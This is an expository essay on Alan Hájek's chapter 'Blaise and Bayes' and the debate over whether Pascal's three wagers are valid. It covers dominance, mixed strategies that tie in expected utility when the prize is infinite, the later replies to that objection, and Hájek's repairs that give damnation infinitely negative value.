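# Alan Hájek's "Blaise and Bayes": infinite rewards and mixed strategies in Pascal's wager

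## Pascal's three wagers, and why the first is invalid

*Blaise and Bayes* (2012), a book chapter by the philosopher Alan Hájek, is about Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the best bet for someone who cannot know whether God exists. Blaise Pascal (1623–1662), a French mathematician and early probability theorist, appealed to self-interest rather than offering another proof of God. He argued that comparing what you stand to win and lose shows that you should wager for God, which means believing in God or taking steps meant to lead to belief. In 1972 the philosopher Ian Hacking distinguished three such arguments in Pascal's notes. He restated them in terms of Bayesian decision theory, the theory of rational choice for people who attach probabilities to what they are unsure of, and judged all three valid. Hájek argues that all three are invalid. He then offers two valid reformulations,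 with new rules for comparing acts whose expected value is infinite or undefined.

Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, addressed only the best known of the three arguments, the one with an infinite prize. Its critics, including J. L. Mackie, Nicholas Rescher and Hacking, had mostly disputed its premises and accepted that it was valid. Hájek granted the premises but argued that the conclusion doesn't follow, because tossing a coin to decide whether to believe has the same infinite expected value as believing. The 2012 chapter extended the charge of invalidity to the other two arguments. Hájek (2018), in *The (In)validity of Pascal's Wager*, kept that verdict, added that Hacking had misrepresented Pascal's reasoning in several places, and reviewed twelve reformulations that are valid but depart from what Pascal wrote.

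### Decision tables and dominance

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. To show that an argument is invalid, Hájek needs only one possible case in which all the premises are true and the conclusion is false. It doesn't matter how common the case is, or whether the premises are actually true.

Decision theorists lay out a choice as a table, with the available acts as rows, the possible states of the world as columns, and the value of each outcome (its utility) in the cells. Hájek gives an example in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Pascal's Wager*. A magician is about to toss a coin that, for all you know, could be fair, biased, two-headed or two-tailed. Betting is free and a correct bet pays $1, but someone will give you an extra $1 for betting on heads, whether or not you win.

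| | Heads comes up | Tails comes up |
|---|---|---|
| You bet on heads | 2 | 1 |
| You bet on tails | 0 | 1 |

Betting on heads dominates betting on tails because it pays at least as much in every state and more in one. It also meets a stronger condition, superdominance. One act superdominates another when its worst outcome in any state is at least as good as the other's best outcome in any state, and it does strictly better in at least one state. Here, the worst outcome of betting on heads and the best outcome of betting on tails are both $1.

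None of this required probabilities. With them, you can calculate an act's expected utility by multiplying the value of each outcome by the probability of its state and adding across the row. If p is the probability of heads and you value money at its face value, betting on heads is worth 2p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + p, and betting on tails is worth 0p + 1(1 − p), or 1 − p. For a fair coin, that is $1.50 for heads and 50 cents for tails. Under the standard rule, rationality requires the act with the highest expected utility, if there is one.

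### Three arguments on two sheets of paper

Pascal left his *Pensées* as a heap of notes pinned together. The wager fragment is headed "Infinite—nothing" and fills both sides of two pieces of paper, with writing in all directions, erasures and insertions. The arguments run into one another, so any division of them is partly the reader's own.

In all three wagers, Pascal allows no abstention, so whoever does not wager for God wagers against. Hájek takes the wager in each to be a course of life that lasts until death, not a momentary act of will. Pascal advises the doubter to act as if he believed, by taking holy water and having masses said.

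The first argument Hacking finds in Pascal, the argument from dominance, rests on a single line: "If you gain, you gain all; if you lose, you lose nothing." Pascal has just written that reason cannot settle whether God exists, and he now claims that we can decide how to bet by looking at the outcomes.

The second argument adds a probability. Pascal supposes that the chances of winning and losing are equal and that the stake is one life. If the prize were two lives, you would gain one or lose one, so the expected gain would be zero and you could reasonably play or not. With a prize of three lives, the expected gain is ½ × 2 − ½ × 1, or half a life, and refusing would be imprudent. The actual prize is an eternity of happy life, so the case for playing is even stronger. Hacking called the assumption of equal chances "a monstrous premiss", and it is hard to defend. A lottery ticket either wins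 or loses, but nobody infers from this that it has an even chance. Pascal could answer that reason can help us judge a lottery ticket's chances but not whether God exists, but it isn't clear that total ignorance amounts to a probability of one half.

The third argument, which philosophers usually mean by "Pascal's wager", makes the prize infinite, so the exact probability that God exists no longer matters. Let p be any positive, finite value for that probability, where "finite" rules out infinitesimals, which are positive but smaller than every positive real number. Wagering for God is worth ∞ × p plus something finite, which is infinite, while wagering against God is worth some finite amount. Pascal seems not to have applied this insight consistently, since shortly afterwards he again writes of equal risks of gain and loss.

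### The first wager in full

The usual reconstruction of the dominance argument comes from the decision theorist Edward McClennen, who in 1994 gave it this table:

| | If God exists | If there is no God |
|---|---|---|
| Wagering for God | You gain all | The status quo |
| Wagering against God | Misery | The status quo |

The right-hand column represents Pascal's claim that "you lose nothing". Wagering for God superdominates because its worst outcome, the status quo, is also the best outcome of wagering against God, and because wagering for God is far better if God exists.

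Pascal's own text gives grounds for disputing the table. A few lines earlier, he lists error among the things that human nature shuns, and a person who wagers for a God who does not exist has fallen into error. Pascal also has an imagined opponent object, "I may perhaps wager too much." If a religious life requires any sacrifice, the two cells on the right are unequal, and wagering for God no longer has even ordinary dominance. These objections challenge a premise, whereas Hájek argues that the conclusion does not follow even if the table is exactly right.

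Superdominance does give the argument one advantage over ordinary dominance, which is reliable only when the choice of act doesn't affect which state comes about. Suppose the magician changes the prizes so that a bet on heads pays $3 if the coin lands heads and $1 if it lands tails, while a bet on tails pays $2 if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Betting on heads is now a dollar better however the coin lands. But if the magician can control the coin, and always makes it land against the bet, then betting on heads brings $1 and betting on tails brings $2. In the original table, a bet on heads brings at least $1 and a bet on tails at most $1, so betting on heads is never worse, even if the magician controls the coin.

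The worry is natural in theology. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager*, Hájek raises the possibility that God helps people to wager. If so, God's existence is more probable given that you wager for God than given that you don't. Let p be the probability that God exists if you wager for God, and q the probability if you wager against. Write G for gaining all, S for the status quo and M for misery.

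- Wagering for God is worth pG + (1 − p)S, which is never less than S.
- Wagering against God is worth qM + (1 − q)S, which is never more than S.

Wagering for God never has a lower value than wagering against, whatever influence the act has on the state, but the two values can be equal. The difference between them is p(G − S) + q(S − M), which is zero if p and q are both zero. Someone who is certain that there is no God therefore gets the status quo either way and may wager for or against, whereas Pascal concluded that you should wager for God "without hesitation". This holds even if G is infinite, on the usual convention that zero times infinity is zero. Similarly, once you know that the magician's coin has two tails, both bets bring $1 and you may take either.

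### May anyone give God probability zero?

The dominance argument could be defended by adding the premise that no rational person would be certain that God does not exist. Many philosophers accept a principle called regularity, which forbids giving probability zero to anything that could be true, and Hájek remarked in 2003 that it would give Pascal a quick argument for a positive probability. But Pascal presents the dominance argument as if it were complete without such a premise, and he does not state one until he reaches the argument with the infinite prize.

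Regularity also requires positive probability only for what is possible. Some atheists hold that the idea of a being who is all-knowing, all-powerful and perfectly good contains a contradiction. If they are right, God's existence is impossible, and they can assign it probability zero without violating regularity.

A person who thinks that God is possible but gives that possibility probability zero is a harder case. This position is less strange than it sounds, since an atom of radium may decay at exactly noon even though a continuous probability distribution gives every instant probability zero. In a later survey, *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, Hájek and Jackson hold that such a person may ignore the expected-utility calculation but should be moved by Pascal's dominance argument. This is in tension with the claim that the dominance argument is invalid, although they add that it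 faces other objections and refer the reader to the 2012 chapter for them. The issue is whether a state with probability zero can break a tie. If it can, as long as the state is possible, then this person has a reason to wager, because wagering loses nothing and might gain something. An atheist who thinks God impossible has no such reason, because for that atheist the left-hand column lists things that cannot happen, and one such case is enough to make the argument invalid.

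A defender could instead add the rule "always perform a superdominant act" as a premise. The argument would then be trivially valid, but the new premise is false of the atheist just described.

### What if there is no probability at all?

A subtler defence takes Pascal at his word that "Reason can decide nothing here." Perhaps he means that you should assign no probability to God's existence, not even zero. Decision theorists call this a decision under uncertainty, as opposed to a decision under risk, and McClennen reads the passage that way. The objection that relies on assigning probability zero would then fail. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hájek grants that the argument is "apparently valid" with this extra premise, but points out that the premise contradicts Pascal's later assumption that you give God's existence a positive probability.

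One could resolve the contradiction by saying that Pascal addresses different readers in turn, first those who assign no probability at all to God's existence and then those who assign a positive one. This is consistent, and saves the more famous argument, if rationality merely permits you to have no probability. But rationality may then permit other attitudes too, and the first argument still needs the missing premise, a reason why assigning zero is not one of them. If rationality instead requires you to have no probability, that rules out zero and saves the first argument, but it also rules out the positive probability that the more famous argument needs.

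Even "apparently valid" may be too generous. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes, Hájek says that it was "too quick" to suppose that rationality requires a superdominant act, and that his 2012 chapter explains why. The coin example suggests what might be wrong. Betting on heads seems plainly right when you know nothing about the coin, but surely in part because you have not ruled heads out. Someone who had not assigned heads any probability, and who also thought heads might be impossible, would have less reason to bet. This is a reconstruction of the doubt, and it is a weaker objection than the case of the convinced atheist, since a free bet that might pay still looks worth taking.

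### Making the argument stronger

In the 2012 chapter, Hájek strengthens McClennen's form of the first wager in two ways that he considers faithful to Pascal's text, and finds the argument still invalid. He considers increasingly strong senses of superdominance and argues that none is strong enough to make the better act rationally required.

The chapter calls the sense defined above "superdominance+". Finnigan explains in *The Buddha's Lucky Throw and Pascal's Wager*, which compares Pascal with an early Buddhist text, that the plus sign marks a difference from McClennen. McClennen required only that every outcome of one act be at least as good as every outcome of the other. By that standard, two acts that both lead to the status quo in every state superdominate each other, which can hardly be a reason to choose either. Superdominance+ adds that one act must do strictly better somewhere.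 Hájek points out in 2018 that Pascal's words support more than this, since gaining everything is better than any outcome of wagering against God.

Improvements of this sort fall short because gaining everything, however good, happens only if God exists. Someone who assigns zero probability to God's existence still compares one status quo with another, so the two options remain tied. To break the tie, Pascal would have to change what happens if God does not exist.

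### The closing passage

At the end of the fragment he does just that. He tells the doubter that a believer will be "faithful, humble, grateful, generous, a sincere friend, truthful", will miss some poisonous pleasures but have others, and will "gain in this life". Hájek turns this into a fourth table, with the outcomes in order of value:

| | If God exists | If there is no God |
|---|---|---|
| Wagering for God | You gain all (best) | A better life on earth (second best) |
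| Wagering against God | Misery (worst) | An ordinary life on earth (third best) |

The worst outcome of wagering for God is now strictly better than the best outcome of wagering against. Hájek calls this superduperdominance. (His encyclopedia entry cites the 2018 chapter for the term, while Finnigan credits the 2012 chapter.) The argument is valid because wagering for God is worth at least the second-best outcome and wagering against God at most the third-best. The two therefore can't tie at any probability of God's existence, including zero, and it makes no difference if God is impossible. The argument also doesn't depend on infinite utility. Strictly speaking, there is no longer a wager, since you do better by wagering for God whatever happens.

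Some presentations of the first wager tacitly use this stronger premise. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God*, the philosopher Paul Saka illustrates the dominance argument with 250 units of happiness for believers in a godless world and 200 for unbelievers, who lack the comforts of religion. With those numbers the argument is valid whatever the probability that God exists. But "you lose nothing" means only that the believer does no worse, so the extra 50 units have to come from the closing passage.

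The argument then depends on whether the fourth table is true, and the table makes a strong claim. A religious life must be better on earth than an irreligious one for every person the argument addresses, even after subtracting whatever they give up. Saka's counterexamples are the happy hedonist and the miserable puritan. Pascal had earlier answered the fear of wagering too much with an argument in which wagering means giving up a life, but he now says that you have given nothing.

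The benefit must also come from wagering. Finnigan raises this difficulty for the Buddhist argument, which recommends belief in rebirth partly because believers behave well and the wise praise them for it. People who deny rebirth might behave just as well for other reasons, and would then earn the same praise. Likewise, an atheist can be generous, truthful and a good friend. If wagering adds nothing to that, the payoffs in the right-hand column are equal again, as in the earlier table, which did not support Pascal's conclusion.

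The left-hand column is not safe either. Superduperdominance compares every outcome of one act with every outcome of the other, so a single cell can make it fail. Rescher considered a forgiving God who gives the infinite reward to believers and unbelievers alike. If God is like that, the best outcome of wagering against God is salvation, which is far better than the pleasant life on earth that is all wagering for God guarantees.

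## Why a coin toss does as well as belief when the prize is infinite

The third wager makes no promise that a religious life is pleasanter. Life on earth may even be worse for the believer, because no finite loss can outweigh an infinite gain. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hájek sets out the argument in three premises:

1. The outcomes have the values in the table below, where a, b and c are finite numbers.
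2. Rationality requires you to give God's existence a positive, finite probability.
3. Rationality requires you to perform the act with the highest expected utility, if there is one.

The conclusion is that rationality requires you to wager for God.

| | If God exists | If there is no God |
|---|---|---|
| Wagering for God | ∞ | a |
| Wagering against God | b | c |

Pascal came close to stating the third premise, though it sounds modern. He wrote that a gambler should weigh a certain stake against an uncertain gain in proportion to the chances of winning and losing. With a one-in-four chance of winning $20, the chances of winning and losing are as 1 to 3, so the stake and the net gain should be too, which makes the fair stake $5. This is also the expected value, a quarter of $20. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes, Hájek shows that the fair stake always equals the expected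 value. If P is the chance of winning W, and s is the fair stake, Pascal's rule gives s/(W − s) = P/(1 − P), which simplifies to s = PW.

### The arithmetic of infinity

The calculation depends on two rules for ∞. Adding any real number to ∞ gives ∞, and multiplying ∞ by any positive real number gives ∞. Hájek calls these properties reflexivity under addition and reflexivity under multiplication. Pascal states a case of the addition rule: "Unity joined to infinity adds nothing to it." The rule suits his theology, in which salvation is the best thing there could be, so nothing could improve it.

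Multiplication is what lets the argument reach every doubter. Let p be your probability that God exists.

- Wagering for God is worth ∞ × p + a(1 − p), which is ∞.
- Wagering against God is worth bp + c(1 − p), which is finite. Call this value F.

Standard decision theory does not allow infinite values, because they violate a requirement called continuity. Hájek and Jackson illustrate this with an imaginary dial that controls your chance of winning a prize, where you get nothing if you lose. As you turn the dial down from certainty to zero, you should reach a setting at which the gamble is worth exactly a dollar to you. If the prize is salvation and its value is infinite, there is no such setting, since any positive chance of salvation is better than the dollar and a zero chance is worse. Some critics therefore reject infinite utilities altogether, but Hájek grants them to Pascal for the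 sake of argument.

### Letting chance decide

Suppose that you toss a fair coin, and wager for God if it lands heads and against God if it lands tails. Decision theorists call this a mixed strategy, because a chance device chooses between the acts. You have a one-half chance of an option worth ∞ and a one-half chance of an option worth F:

½ × ∞ + ½ × F = ∞

The toss is worth exactly as much as wagering for God outright. Now replace the coin with a lottery of a million tickets, and wager for God only if ticket number 1 wins:

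(1/1,000,000) × ∞ + (999,999/1,000,000) × F = ∞

If a strategy leads you to wager for God with probability q, its expected utility is q × ∞ + (1 − q) × F. This is infinite for every positive, finite q. Hájek also considers wagering for God only if you see a meteor pass through a mountainside by quantum tunnelling.

The strategies differ greatly in how likely they are to bring salvation. Suppose you think there is one chance in ten that God exists:

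| Strategy | Chance of wagering for God | Chance of salvation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for God outright | 1 | 1 in 10 | ∞ |
| Toss a fair coin | 1/2 | 1 in 20 | ∞ |
| Rely on one ticket in a million | 1/1,000,000 | 1 in 10 million | ∞ |
| Wager against God outright | 0 | 0 | F |

The third premise requires the act with the highest expected utility only "if there is one", and here infinitely many strategies tie for the highest. The argument is therefore invalid, because all three premises can be true while wagering for God is only one of the things you may do.

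A defender might answer that Hájek has rejected the first premise, since he adds options that Pascal's table leaves out. Hájek replies in an endnote that decision theorists normally list only the basic acts. The mixed strategies are implicitly included, and there are too many to list as rows. He concedes that it may not matter much whether the argument is invalid or has a false premise, because it fails either way.

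Even if a coin toss does as well as belief, Pascal's premises still rule out wagering against God outright, which, as Hájek and Jackson point out, has only finite expected utility. A doubter who accepts those premises must take some chance of ending up a believer, but resolving to believe if a single lottery ticket wins would be enough. That requires far less than the life of holy water and masses that Pascal recommends.

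Hájek credits the problem to Richard Jeffrey, who observed in 1983 that a .99 chance of heaven and a .01 chance are equally good if heaven is infinitely valuable, although anyone would and should strongly prefer the .99 chance. Antony Duff argued in 1986 that every course of action has infinite expected value, since each leaves some chance that you will come to believe. In the 2003 paper, Hájek turned these observations into a general argument about mixed strategies. He also insisted that the probabilities are those of a particular person, whereas Duff had written as if they were the same for everyone.

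### The second wager

The second wager sets p at one half. In the abstract of the 2012 chapter, Hájek counts this wager among the invalid arguments, and Draper (2013) reports the same verdict in his review of *Probability in the Philosophy of Religion*. Neither the abstract nor the review gives a separate reason for this verdict, but the 2003 paper suggests one.

In the earlier game, you stake one life on an even chance of winning three. Playing has an expected gain of half a life, tossing a coin to decide whether to play has an expected gain of a quarter of a life, and refusing has none, so playing is the single best option. But if the prize is an eternity of happiness with infinite value, playing is worth ½ × ∞ and tossing a coin first is worth ¼ × ∞. These are equal, so playing no longer has an advantage over the toss. On this reconstruction, the second wager is invalid for the same reason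 as the third. It would be valid if the prize were enormous but finite, though it would still depend on the implausible premise of equal chances.

### When every act ties

The coin is not necessary. Suppose you ignore Pascal and go for a beer. You might still wager for God one day, and if you give this any positive, finite probability, going for a beer has infinite expected utility. Hájek argues that even practising devil worship to avoid belief has infinite expected utility, because the effort might fail. Every act therefore has the same expected utility, including the attempt to wager against God.

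Unlike the coin-toss argument, this conclusion requires that you assign a positive probability to ending up a believer whatever you do. The principle of regularity would guarantee this, but Hájek calls the appeal to it "overkill", since you only need to have such a probability in fact. This larger tie does not hold for someone who is certain of never converting, though that person could still toss a coin if they could act on the result.

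The extension also depends on whether you can commit yourself to wagering against God for life. The values b and c apply to someone who wagers against God until death. Hájek takes Pascal to hold that someone who wagers against God now, but later comes to believe and keeps the belief until death, still receives the infinite reward. So if all you can do today is set out on an irreligious life, you have not chosen the bottom row of the table for good. Your expected utility would be finite if you could bind yourself never to change your mind.

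In 2024 Hájek added that a person still deliberating about the wager might already have infinite expected utility, because the deliberation could end in belief. Some philosophers deny that you can rationally assign probabilities to your own acts while you are deciding among them, which would make the expected utility of deliberating undefined. Hájek rejects their view, but argues that it would not help Pascal anyway, since an infinite value is not greater than an undefined one. As Hájek and Jackson explain, you could not show that wagering for God has the highest expected utility.

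If every act has the same expected utility, you have no reason to choose one over another. Hájek treats this result as absurd, and therefore as grounds for rejecting an assumption that led to it (a reductio ad absurdum). Either decision theory is at fault or it cannot use infinite utilities in this simple way.

### Choosing the best chance of salvation

The most direct reply is to break the tie by probability. George Schlesinger proposed in 1994 that when the expected utilities are infinite, you should choose the option most likely to win the prize. Joshua Golding suggested a similar rule in the same year. If the probability that God exists is one in ten, wagering outright gives you a one-in-ten chance of salvation and the coin toss gives you one in twenty, so by this rule you should wager outright.

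Adding this rule makes the argument valid, but the rule is Schlesinger's and Pascal never appeals to it, so the original argument remains invalid. Roy Sorensen objected that the rule is ad hoc. With finite prizes you don't need it, because a better chance of the prize already means a higher expected utility. Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, offers a more principled basis by comparing options through ratios of utilities instead of assigning each an absolute value.

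Dominance could break the tie between wagering outright and tossing the coin without any special rule for infinite prizes, but only if religion leaves the wagerer no worse off in a godless world. If the coin lands heads, the two options have the same result. If it lands tails and God exists, wagering outright brings ∞ and the toss brings only b. If it lands tails and there is no God, wagering outright brings a and the toss brings c. Wagering outright therefore dominates the toss if a is at least as great as c. If a is smaller than c, neither option dominates. Pascal admits in this argument that the wagerer stakes something, so he can't assume that a is at least as great as c.

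Hájek and Jackson raise the further difficulty that perhaps nobody can believe at will. The real choice would then be between steps that might lead to belief, such as trying or intending to believe. Under Schlesinger's rule, the best step would be the one most likely to produce belief, but Pascal's table does not distinguish between them.

### Tossing the coin again

Monton (2011), in *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager*, tries to save the argument without a tie-breaking rule. He accepts that rolling a die to decide whether to believe has infinite expected utility. But suppose you will believe only if you roll a 1, and you roll another number. You are still an unbeliever, and that roll no longer gives you any prospect of the reward. If it was rational to roll before, it is rational to roll again, and so on until a 1 comes up. With a fixed number of sides, this happens after finitely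 many rolls with probability 1. Monton concludes that, since you can foresee this, you may as well believe now.

Hájek had anticipated part of this in 2003, when he wrote that if the coin lands the wrong way, you still have infinite expected utility "whatever you do next". Monton compares this with a lottery ticket that has a 10% chance of winning $500. It is worth $50 before the draw, but nothing once it has lost.

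Monton is right about the ticket, and about a coin toss by itself. But Hájek's remark follows his argument that every act has some chance of leading to belief. If that is true, you have infinite expected utility after the toss because you may later come to believe, even though the toss itself is now worthless. Monton concedes that he has no answer to this larger tie. His defence covers only people who can choose to believe, and Pascal's imagined doubter complains that he is so made that he cannot believe.

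Monton also describes a delayed strategy that his own reply does not rule out. You decide to remain an unbeliever for 50 years and then believe. The plan has infinite expected utility as long as you have some chance of living that long, and no unlucky roll reduces that utility in the meantime. So even a person who can believe at will has an alternative to wagering for God now.

Robertson answered Monton in 2012 with a strategy that uses dice with more and more sides. You roll a 4-sided die, then a 9-sided one, then a 16-sided one, and so on through the square numbers, and you believe only if a 1 comes up. Each roll has infinite expected utility because its chance of success is positive. Your chance of still being an unbeliever is 3/4 after one roll, 3/4 × 8/9 = 2/3 after two, and 2/3 × 15/16 = 5/8 after three. After n rolls it is (n + 2)/(2n + 2), which approaches one half, so even if you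 rolled forever, you would have only an even chance of becoming a believer.

Kenny Easwaran and Monton replied that you could, in principle, complete Robertson's infinite sequence in a minute by making each roll take half as long as the one before. If you still didn't believe at the end, you would face the same choice again. They proved that if you follow mixed strategies at uncountably many times (more than even an infinite list could hold), each with a positive chance of leading you to wager for God, then with probability 1 you will do so at one of them. Infinitely many of those chances must exceed some fixed amount, such as one in a thousand, so they can't all shrink as they do in Robertson's sequence.

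Nobody can roll a die uncountably many times. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Easwaran and Monton admit this but hold that you should do what an idealised version of yourself would eventually do. That is an additional, debatable premise. Under the wager's third premise, you should compare the acts open to you, and you may have time for only a few rolls. Their reply also does not address the delayed strategy or the larger tie.

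### A better chance of an infinite good

Jackson and Rogers, in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, call the mixed-strategies objection a structural problem but not a substantive one. They imagine two equally pleasant heavens that last forever. You have a 0.000001 chance of entering the first and a 0.999999 chance of entering the second, and if you fail you cease to exist. You should obviously prefer the second. Hájek and Jackson make the same point with chances of 0.1 and 0.9.

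The example is convincing, but it does not show that Pascal's argument is valid. Jeffrey had used nearly the same comparison to show what goes wrong when a decision theorist allows infinite utilities. If you ought to prefer the 0.9 chance, then the rule Pascal relied on, which ranks the two chances equally, is incomplete.

Jackson and Rogers therefore compare infinite rewards differently. They assume that a person can enjoy only a finite amount of happiness at any moment, though possibly forever. For each option, they multiply that amount by the probability of receiving it and by a length of time, then find the ratio that the options' totals approach as the time grows. An eternity at 100 units a day is then 100 times as good as an eternity at 1 unit a day. Tossing a coin to decide whether to commit halves the expected reward, so it is no longer as good as committing outright.

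Jackson and Rogers break the tie by replacing ∞ with quantities that change when multiplied by a probability below 1, so your exact probabilities matter again. In their example, Peter gives atheism a probability of 0.5, Islam 0.03 and Christianity 0.01, with the rest spread over five other worldviews. Given the rewards and punishments they assign, Peter should choose Islam. They accept this result because they are defending the view that infinite consequences deserve attention, not Pascal's case for Christianity.

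### Pascal's Revenge

Even if you think Pascal's premises are false, all your acts can still tie in expected utility. Hájek calls this Pascal's Revenge in the same encyclopedia entry. Suppose you give the premises a one-in-a-trillion chance of all being true. If they are true, every act has infinite expected utility, by the argument about the beer. One trillionth of infinity is still infinity, so every act has infinite expected utility for you as well.

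Lowering your confidence in Pascal does not help unless you lower it to zero, which raises the same question of dogmatism as the atheist's assigning zero probability to God's existence. The Revenge relies on the larger tie, because if only the coin-toss point held, you would still have a reason not to wager against God outright. The Revenge also treats doubt about whether Pascal's table is correct like doubt about a coin, as one more probability to multiply by. Someone who thinks infinite utility is meaningless could refuse to do this, arguing that there is no possible situation to which the probability could apply.

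If you do allow the multiplication and also give some positive probability to an infinitely bad outcome, your expected utility becomes ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. You then can't even say that your acts are equally good.

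## Two repairs that make damnation infinitely bad

Tossing a coin to decide whether to wager for God has the same expected utility as wagering outright, because half of ∞ is still ∞. The obvious repair is to give salvation a value that shrinks when multiplied by a probability below 1. In his 2003 paper, Hájek set two conditions for such a repair. First, salvation must still outweigh everything else, however small a positive probability you give to God's existence. Second, the less likely a strategy is to lead you to wager for God, the lower its expected utility must be.

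### A dilemma about the best possible thing

Hájek offered four versions of the wager that meet both conditions. One replaces ∞ with ω, an infinite number in John Conway's system of surreal numbers. Surreal numbers obey the ordinary rules of arithmetic, so ω/2 is smaller than ω and ω/1,000,000 is smaller still, though each is larger than any real number. Wagering for God outright now beats the coin toss, which beats the lottery ticket. Going for a beer still has infinite expected utility if it might end in conversion, but less than wagering outright does.

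The surreal version of the wager fails for some doubters, because the surreal numbers also include infinitesimals such as 1/ω. If someone gives God's existence that probability, the chance of salvation is worth only ω × 1/ω, or 1 unit. Hájek thinks Pascal saw this problem, because Pascal wrote that you must stake everything where there is "not an infinity of chances of loss".

Another version makes salvation finite but enormous. Only finitely many people will ever live, so among those who give God's existence a positive, finite probability, someone gives it the lowest. Suppose this probability is one in a million, and a religious life brings 10 fewer units of happiness if there is no God. If salvation is worth at least 10 million units more than whatever an unbeliever gets if God exists, then wagering for God has the higher expected utility for everyone in the group, and tossing a coin to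 decide whether to wager gives only half the advantage.

Hájek then objected that his own versions do not fit Pascal's view that nothing could improve salvation. If salvation is worth ω or a finite number, it could be better, because adding 1 to either gives a greater number. Where it is worth ω, it could be vastly better, since ω² is as far above ω as ω is above 1. Another version ranks any gain in heavenly value above any gain in earthly value, but God could have created a third kind of value that outranks both.

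Pascal therefore needs a value that is reflexive under addition, so that nothing can improve it, but not reflexive under multiplication by a probability, so that a smaller chance of it is worth less. These two properties seem incompatible. If nothing can improve salvation, doubling it makes no difference, so 2 × ∞ = ∞. Multiplying both sides by one half gives ∞ = ½ × ∞, which is the coin-toss tie again. Hájek's dilemma is that with both kinds of reflexivity the argument is invalid, and with neither, salvation is not the best possible thing. He was willing to bet that any future version would fail in one of these two ways.

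Hájek himself considered one way out, that salvation may reach the limit of how much happiness a human being can enjoy. A greater reward would then make no difference to us, while half a chance of salvation would still be worth half as much as salvation itself. He replied that this only moves the problem, since one can ask why God didn't create us with a higher limit. The philosopher Michael Rota, however, suggests that salvation may be the best thing possible for humans as they are, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes report, and Sylvia Wenmackers points out that a larger number on the scale need not correspond to any reward that could exist. According to Hájek and Jackson, Jackson and Rogers would give up the claim that salvation is unsurpassable, because they find it much less plausible than the claim that a 0.9 chance of an infinite good is better than a 0.1 chance. These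 replies may be right about heaven, but the resulting wager is no longer quite Pascal's.

### Infinite heaven and infinite hell

The four 2003 versions all change the value of salvation. In the 2012 chapter, Hájek changes the outcome for someone who wagers against a God who exists. Draper reports that both reformulations in the chapter give this outcome a value of negative infinity.

Draper also corrects two mistakes in the printed volume. A section heading in the chapter reads "Salvation has Infinite Utility, Damnation has Negative Utility", but it should read "Salvation has Finite Utility, Damnation has Negative Infinite Utility". With an infinite heaven and a finite hell, as printed, the coin toss would again be worth ∞ and the argument would still be invalid. The editors' introduction also says that Hájek considers one of the reformulations consistent with Pascal's theology, but he considers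 neither consistent with it.

The tables and calculations below are a reconstruction from Draper's description, the chapter's abstract and Hájek's later encyclopedia notes. In the version with an infinite heaven, a and c are again finite:

| | If God exists | If there is no God |
|---|---|---|
| Wagering for God | ∞ | a |
| Wagering against God | −∞ | c |

Let p be your positive, finite probability that God exists.

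- Wagering for God is worth ∞ × p + a(1 − p), which is ∞.
- Wagering against God is worth −∞ × p + c(1 − p), which is −∞.
- Tossing a fair coin to decide is worth ½ × ∞ + ½ × (−∞), or ∞ − ∞, which is undefined.

The expression ∞ − ∞ has no value. If it were zero, you could subtract ∞ from both sides of ∞ + 1 = ∞ and conclude that 1 = 0. Any other finite value leads to the same contradiction. The expected utility of the lottery with a million tickets is therefore undefined too, as is that of every strategy that leaves some chance of wagering for God and some chance of wagering against.

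In this table, salvation keeps both kinds of reflexivity, yet the coin toss no longer ties with belief. Hájek's dilemma assumed that any difference between the two would have to come from the value of salvation, but here it comes from the value of damnation.

### Choosing between an infinite value and an undefined one

The argument is still not valid, because ∞ is not higher than an undefined expected utility, so the third premise does not single out belief. This version therefore needs one of the new decision rules that Hájek defends in the chapter. The simplest rule that would work, again a reconstruction, is to prefer an act worth ∞ to any act whose expected utility is undefined.

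This rule never conflicts with dominance in tables like these. An act's expected utility is undefined only if the act has some chance of an infinite loss, and an act worth ∞ has no such chance. So the act worth ∞ does better in any state where the undefined act brings an infinite loss, and the undefined act can't dominate it.

As a general rule, though, it is hard to believe. Suppose one option gives you a one-in-a-trillion chance of heaven and otherwise an ordinary life, while another gives you a one-in-a-trillion chance of hell and otherwise heaven. The second has an undefined expected utility, so the rule requires taking the first. Most people would surely choose the second.

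A more modest rule would be that if one act is better than another, it is also better than any gamble between the two. Wagering for God is worth ∞ and wagering against is worth −∞, so wagering for God is better than tossing a coin to decide between them. The trillion-to-one case doesn't count against this rule, because neither option there is a gamble between the other option and something worse.

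One could also apply the modest rule to Pascal's original table, where wagering against God has only finite value. But the ordinary calculation there gives belief and the coin toss equal expected utility, and the rule would have to overturn that result. In the table with an infinite hell, the ordinary calculation gives no result for the coin toss, so the rule only supplies a missing one. That makes it easier to accept for someone otherwise committed to maximising expected utility, which seems to be the best reason for preferring Hájek's repair to a rule that simply breaks ties.

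There is independent reason to think that expected utility needs a supplement. Hájek's *In Memory of Richard Jeffrey* discusses the St. Petersburg game, in which you toss a coin until it lands heads and receive $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The expected payoff is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. In what Hájek calls the Moscow game, every prize is a dollar larger. That makes it plainly better, but its expected payoff is also infinite.

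Hájek and Jackson describe a rule that gives the right answer here. You subtract one option's payoff from the other's in each state, take the expected value of the differences, and prefer the first option if the result is positive. The Moscow game always pays a dollar more, so the expected difference is a dollar in its favor. The rule can also compare wagering for God outright with tossing a coin to decide. If the coin lands heads, the outcomes are the same, so the difference is zero. (This treats salvation as no better than itself, even though ∞ − ∞ is undefined.) If it lands tails and God exists, the difference is ∞ − (−∞), or ∞, and if it lands tails and there is no God, the difference is finite. The expected difference is therefore infinite, so the rule favors wagering outright.

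But the calculation gives the same result if the unbeliever's fate has finite utility, because ∞ minus any finite number is also ∞. So someone who accepts the method of differences can rescue the original wager without making hell infinitely bad.

### Two kinds of undefined value

Any rule that ranks an infinite value above an undefined one seems at first to contradict Hájek's 2024 argument about deliberation. In it, he argued that the infinite value of belief does not exceed the undefined value of deliberating further, even if you cannot have probabilities for your own acts while deliberating.

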